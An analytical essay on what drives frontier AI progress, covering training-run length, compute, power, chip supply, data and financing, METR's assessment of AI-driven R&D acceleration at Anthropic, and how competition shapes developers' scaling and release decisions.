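Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. It can start training early and run for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If it keeps the same chips and methods throughout the run, and the two together improve at a rate g, then a run of L years gives it an amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) proportional to

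L × e^(−gL)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because an earlier start means older chips and methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of L = 1/g.

Epoch AI estimates that each year, methods become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. So g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of how fast methods improve range from twofold to sixfold a year. If training runs keep lengthening at their recent rate, frontier models will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029.

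The limit on run length is soft. By the same formula, a 12-month run gives 94% of the effective compute of a run of the best length, while a three-month run gives 67%. Developers may also be able to add newer chips partway through, which weakens the argument for waiting for them. But if run lengths do stop growing, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

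### Where a developer's compute goes

The training run that produces a released model uses less than half of the compute a developer spends on research and development. Developers also use compute to run smaller experiments, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

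| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The table also measures spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

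A company behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it.

Companies also need compute to serve their users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of the company's compute. In that case, OpenAI could have made its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, by taking compute from experiments or from serving users.

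OpenAI's supply of chips was also growing quickly. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. When it was developing GPT-5, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up half of its chips for three months. With half of the chips it had at the end of 2025, the same run would have taken less than seven weeks at 30% utilisation.

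At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates for the other leading American developers were 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI (now SpaceXAI). DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Together the five developers had about 6.1 million, a little under 40% of the world's working total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, or systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

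The leading AI companies can grow faster than the supply of chips until they hold most of it. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and keep outgrowing it at that rate, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

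### Electric power

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but companies are installing them faster than that. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025.

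In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power capacity was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts but more computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so it is uncertain which site has more power capacity.

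Developers have found ways around slow grid connections. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI installed gas turbines to power Colossus 2 quickly and placed them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. So far, power seems to have affected where and how companies build more than whether they build.

Scaling may get harder over the next two years. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but the largest site due by then, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. Epoch AI does not track every site, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so most that will open by early 2028 are probably already under construction.

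Power matters more in forecasts for the end of the decade. Epoch AI lowered its assumptions about investment in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) after a first version of the projections implied an unreasonably high demand for electricity in 2030. In the revised median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion in 2030, and then shortages of power and chips slow the growth.

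### Chip supply

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on ASML of the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest features, and on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In 2025 the bottlenecks were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

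Suppliers are expanding production, and output can rise quickly when they do. TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

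Demand may be growing even faster. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens users want was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Nvidia's latest chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if requests were short, but only 500 million if each request included a long document or a large body of code. Estimated demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The comparison is rough, partly because outsiders don't know the size of the models in use, and many tokens may come from small ones. But the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May, which suggests a shortage. A shortage also affects training, because a developer that is turning customers away has to choose between serving them and running a larger experiment.

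### Training data

Epoch AI has estimated the stock of good public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times Grok 4's training compute, a level that growth of fivefold a year would reach in about two and a half years. Developers that train smaller models on extra text would run out sooner.

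Companies have responded by making data. A model can write many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program can keep the ones that pass a check. Developers also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in score. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess the companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

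How far this can go is disputed. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI to learn how to learn from much less data, as people do, and then to carry that skill from one digital field to another. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist. Much of what a chip engineer knows, for instance, has never been written down, and recording it would take months before anyone could start learning how to use it. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, says good environments need experts who are in short supply.

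The success of recent models in mathematics and programming supports Davidson's view for tasks where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about work whose results take years to appear, such as running a company. Limited data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven across subjects than to stop the growth in compute.

### Capital

The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on track to spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. To keep increasing their spending, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

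Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, with Anthropic's payments servicing the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

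Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt in the Anthropic chip deal. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion, or 13% of the total, that was backed only by Anthropic and the chips. They wanted the higher rate partly because that portion has no guarantee and partly because it is the last to be repaid.

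Broadcom's guarantee is weaker because it covers payments for equipment that Broadcom itself sells. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose sales just as lenders called on the guarantee. Anthropic's deals show that lenders will finance rapid growth while revenue is rising, but the deals have not yet been through a downturn.

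## How much of recent progress comes from computing power, and how much from better methods?

A year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known, yet models had improved a great deal. Figures that companies and outside researchers published in late 2026 suggest that most of the improvement did not come from bigger training runs, although much of it also used computing power.

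### Dividing up the growth

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so it combines the two sources of progress. If efficiency doubles, a developer can build the same model with half the compute, or use the same compute to build one that would previously have taken twice as much.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold, and logarithms give each source's share:

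ln 5 + ln 6 = 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40 = ln 30

Compute contributes 1.61 of the 3.40, or 47%, and better methods contribute the other 53%.

The split depends heavily on how fast efficiency and training compute are growing, and nobody outside the companies knows either rate well. Efficiency may be growing as slowly as twofold a year, and growth in training compute may have fallen well below fivefold a year since 2025.

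| Growth in efficiency per year | Compute's share if compute grows 5× | Compute's share if compute grows 2× |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 50% |
| 3× | 59% | 39% |
| 6× | 47% | 28% |

### Measuring efficiency

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks wear out within a few years as models approach full marks, so no single test covers both GPT-3 and a current model. The paper gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise:

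expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as results from other models link their tests. Researchers can then work out how much less training compute a later model needed to reach an earlier model's position on the scale.

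Efficiency measured this way is a residual, meaning it includes every improvement that training compute doesn't explain. Some of these improvements come from better network designs, while others come from cleaner data, distillation from a larger model, or practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Errors in the compute figures also carry over into the residual. If outsiders believe a new model took five times as much compute as it did, they will underestimate its efficiency by a factor of five.

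A deeper problem is that some methods save compute only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments on small models explained a factor of less than 10, and other innovations in the literature explained another factor of less than 10. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

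The share of compute a new method saves can grow with the budget. Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well on some small compute budget, but the reducible loss falls as C^−0.12 with the old method and as C^−0.15 with the new one, where C is compute. If the budget grows by a factor of x, the old method needs x^1.25 times the original compute to match the new one (0.15 divided by 0.12 is 1.25), so the new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of x^0.25. There is no saving at the original budget, but the saving is tenfold when the budget is 10,000 times larger and a hundredfold when it is 100 million times larger.

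The invention in this example would have been worthless without the extra compute, which would have achieved much less on its own. A developer needed both to get the saving, but the logarithmic split attributes it entirely to better methods.

### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

The best evidence that methods have mattered more than computing power comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many took far less, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He and McCandlish both worked on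 the 2020 scaling laws, so they are unlikely to underrate compute.

A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was by definition better than Grok 4. If Anthropic trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that was less than a fifth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. This is consistent with an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, but the comparison is rough because xAI may have trained Grok 4 less efficiently than other companies could have at the time.

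The disclosure covers only "most" models, which may not include the largest ones. Its figure also describes individual training runs, so it would not normally count failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose outputs a developer used to teach a smaller one. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for doing more with less. Still, it knows how much compute it used, while outsiders have had to guess.

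### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's pretraining losses are a different measure of progress because they exclude gains from reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links particular levels of loss to the abilities that appeared at those levels.

| Loss (log-perplexity) | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
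| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a recent model | a run of answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | further major abilities, not yet known |

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the main exception. The losses began to drop quickly with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

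Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.90 per token would rise to 1.00 even if the model had learned just as much. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, which is unclear, the losses understate how much its models improved during those years. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has also questioned whether the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

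Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. He also says that it doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected to comparing companies' scores directly, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

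The unknown floor makes it especially hard to convert loss into effective compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about seven times the effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.40, and about 120 times if the floor is 0.65. Neither number is an estimate of what OpenAI achieved, because the exponent for its code may also differ from the one for DeepMind's text. But the same losses are compatible with either modest or enormous progress.

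Loss can't be used to separate compute from methods either, because a bigger training run, a better network design and cleaner data can all lower it. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. It does not say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute.

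### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by comparing loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures what finished models can do. The figures below are from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

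GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that pretraining loss misses a large part of progress, but they do not show that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging the effect of better pretraining, since neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. Reasoning training helped about twice as much, and a developer could have combined the two.

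The figures also don't show that methods replaced compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and both models use far more compute per answer than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new method for turning more compute into better answers. The comparison therefore separates pretraining from everything after it, and both used compute.

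Wider measures of progress also sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI found that progress on this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

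Two similar bends could still be noise, so Epoch AI ran a stricter test on four measures of capability in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* It fitted several types of curve to the earlier data, including straight lines and curves that steepen, and checked which best predicted data it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models were the likely cause.

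Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work on AI forecasting, consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Khatri and colleagues' result for larger models gives some reason for doubt, though it can't establish how far post-training could take a frontier model.

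### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Companies know their own compute and efficiency but rarely let outsiders check. METR got an unusually close look when its staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

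METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. According to METR's findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

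METR's overall judgment is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends on which data are used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included new, unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

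METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most important finding for the claim that compute drives capability. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown at the same rate as before and contributed as much progress each year as it used to, but that would not explain why total yearly progress roughly doubled.

Methods would then have had to improve much faster. In the earlier example, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. If AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 30^1.9, or about 640, each year. If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow about 130-fold. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, efficiency has to grow about 17-fold.

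A 130-fold annual reduction in compute seems too large to take literally. The starting figures are for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own may differ. AECI also favours tasks with easily checked answers, which suit reinforcement learning, and METR warns that this could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Some of the gain is probably better described as new abilities on these tasks than as a way to get the old abilities with less compute.

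### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI assistance supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress. Without it, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

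Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought.

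Even if the answers were accurate, a company could still be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times faster but can't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The whole project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what caused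 the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

This leaves the public with METR's judgment and a benchmark trend. METR's judgment deserves some weight, partly because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. METR was also willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. The companion piece *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR said the public version understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

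### No clear acceleration at Google DeepMind

A few weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon reached a different conclusion, finding no significant overall speed-up of the company's own AI research. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. Staff handed 11.9% of changes over entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

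Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more investment and computing power.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An increase of 1.3 times is at the low end of what METR thinks possible for Anthropic, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The companies also chose different starting points. Google DeepMind compared progress before and after April 2026, so if its research had already sped up in late 2025, its baseline would already include part of that gain.

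| Company | Measure | Change in pace | Main explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI | 1.9× since October 2025 | AI assistance |
| OpenAI | pretraining loss | steep improvement in 2026 | long-term research and compute |
| Google DeepMind | index of 92 tests | 1.3× since April 2026, not significant | investment and compute, for Argon's high score |

Some of this may reflect real differences between the companies, and Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research. But the kinds of evidence also differ, because METR is an outside group that saw internal data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind assessed themselves. Google's statements were not entirely consistent, either. In the same week as the safety report, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors.

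### What "compute-driven" can still mean

Progress up to GPT-4 fits the "compute-driven" account much better than progress in 2025 and 2026 does, if "compute-driven" means that models improve mainly because each final training run is bigger than the last. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with training runs several times smaller than Grok 4's, and o3 beat a model with a lower (better) pretraining loss. METR found a marked acceleration that growth in training compute can't explain.

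Final training runs take only a small part of a developer's compute, and much of the rest goes to finding better methods. Small experiments are often not enough to find them. If a method's advantage grows with scale, as with transformers, a laboratory that can run only small experiments may never notice it. Kaplan, who credits most recent progress to algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

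AI assistance also uses compute. Anthropic's agents need chips to write code and plan experiments, so the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI depends partly on how many agents the company can run. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute to run their own models as ordinary users do. Even if that figure is imprecise, an outsider with access to the same model but less compute would not get the same research out of it.

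The claim that compute drives AI progress is easy to make too broad to be wrong. Nearly all AI research uses computers, so one could credit compute with any discovery, even one that came from a good idea and an experiment that used little compute. A version worth testing is that progress would slow markedly if a developer's total supply of compute stopped growing, even if the developer kept its researchers and AI models.

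No one has tested how a leading company would progress with a fixed supply of compute. METR looked for signs that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months and found no strong evidence that it would, but it changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and is not confident in the result. Anthropic's supply was also growing fast throughout the period, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if supply were fixed.

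The steady growth in chips may therefore matter more than the size of the largest training run. A company that buys twice as many chips can run more experiments, more reinforcement learning and more AI researchers. It can then release a better model that took no more compute to train than the last one.

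## Does competition push developers to scale?

More chips help a company improve its models, but that alone doesn't explain the hurry, which is usually attributed to rivalry. Testing this explanation requires cases in which a competitor's move led a developer to train with more compute, or release sooner, than its customers and its own plans would have led it to. The well-documented cases mostly concern release dates and how companies divide the compute they already have. There is much less evidence that rivalry makes the largest training runs bigger.

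### Users who follow the best model

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. Google's chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, according to *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently* (Lee, 2025). On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

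It is less clear that the code red caused the release. *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after 'code red' declared* (The Independent, 2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had moved the launch forward because of its competitors. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the model had taken many months and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the timing. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. At most, the code red moved the launch by days or weeks. OpenAI could shift chips and staff between projects, but it could not quickly add computing capacity, because large data centres take about two years to build.

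The code red was based on a fear that users would leave, and the evidence for that is mixed. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later found Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said people readily switched platforms when Gemini 4 Neon worked better for them, but Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* notes that he gave no user numbers. The evidence from programming is better. OpenAI had an early lead there, but Kahn reports that, according to some figures, Anthropic was ahead among business customers by late 2025.

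Falling prices put pressure on every developer, even one with loyal users. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, tracks the "AI economic frontier", the best model available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. The price of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. A company that stopped improving its models would have to cut its prices at that rate to keep up. This gives developers a strong reason to improve their models, but not necessarily to train bigger ones, since a small, cheap model can also be on the frontier.

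Google's releases in 2026 show how short the release cycle has become. On its July earnings call, Google said it would release models or updates almost monthly. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets this as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 1 October. Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model, replaced it about seven weeks later, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

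Kavukcuoglu credits the faster releases to AI that helps build its successors. That may be how Google could release models so quickly, and rivalry is why it released each improvement instead of saving several for one launch. But Google's own safety report that autumn found no significant speed-up in its research, so rivalry may explain more of the pace than Kavukcuoglu suggests.

### Investors, staff and chips

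A developer that spends more than it earns also has to convince investors that it will stay among the leaders. At the time of the code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Anthropic's safety work made this harder.

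Investors don't always reward spending, though. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in autumn 2026 because investors feared its plan to spend $205 billion that year, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Alphabet had raised the plan from $190 billion in July, and *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) still gave the higher figure at the end of November. Alphabet can ignore investors for a while because it has other profitable businesses. A start-up that depends on outside money has less freedom, which could push it to spend either more or less.

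Even a company under heavy pressure from competitors may hold back when a wrong forecast could ruin it. Amodei said that Anthropic's compute purchases are comparable to those of the biggest companies, but that it would rather leave some demand unmet than risk bankruptcy by ordering too much. According to Fortune, he accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risks.

Developers also compete for researchers. By December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta's new AI laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). High pay is only indirect evidence that competition pushes developers to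 scale. The link is probably that researchers need chips for their experiments, so a company that falls behind in compute may find it harder to keep them.

Chips are scarce too, and any that one developer reserves are unavailable to the others. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a deal to use up to one million of Google's chips, according to Lee. A shortage gives every developer a reason to order early, before it knows exactly what it will need. However, a company would sign the same contracts if it simply expected its sales to grow. Google also doesn't fit a simple account of rivalry, because it earns money by helping one of DeepMind's main competitors to scale.

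### Fear of a lasting lead

Some people inside the companies expect being first to bring much more than a few months of good sales. Jacob Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements.

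The fear of falling behind makes most sense if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two companies are three months apart and improve at the same speed. The leader then builds an AI that doubles its pace. By the time its rival builds the same AI three months later, the leader has made six months' progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. If each new AI doubles the pace again, the gap keeps doubling, even though the rival is never more than three months behind.

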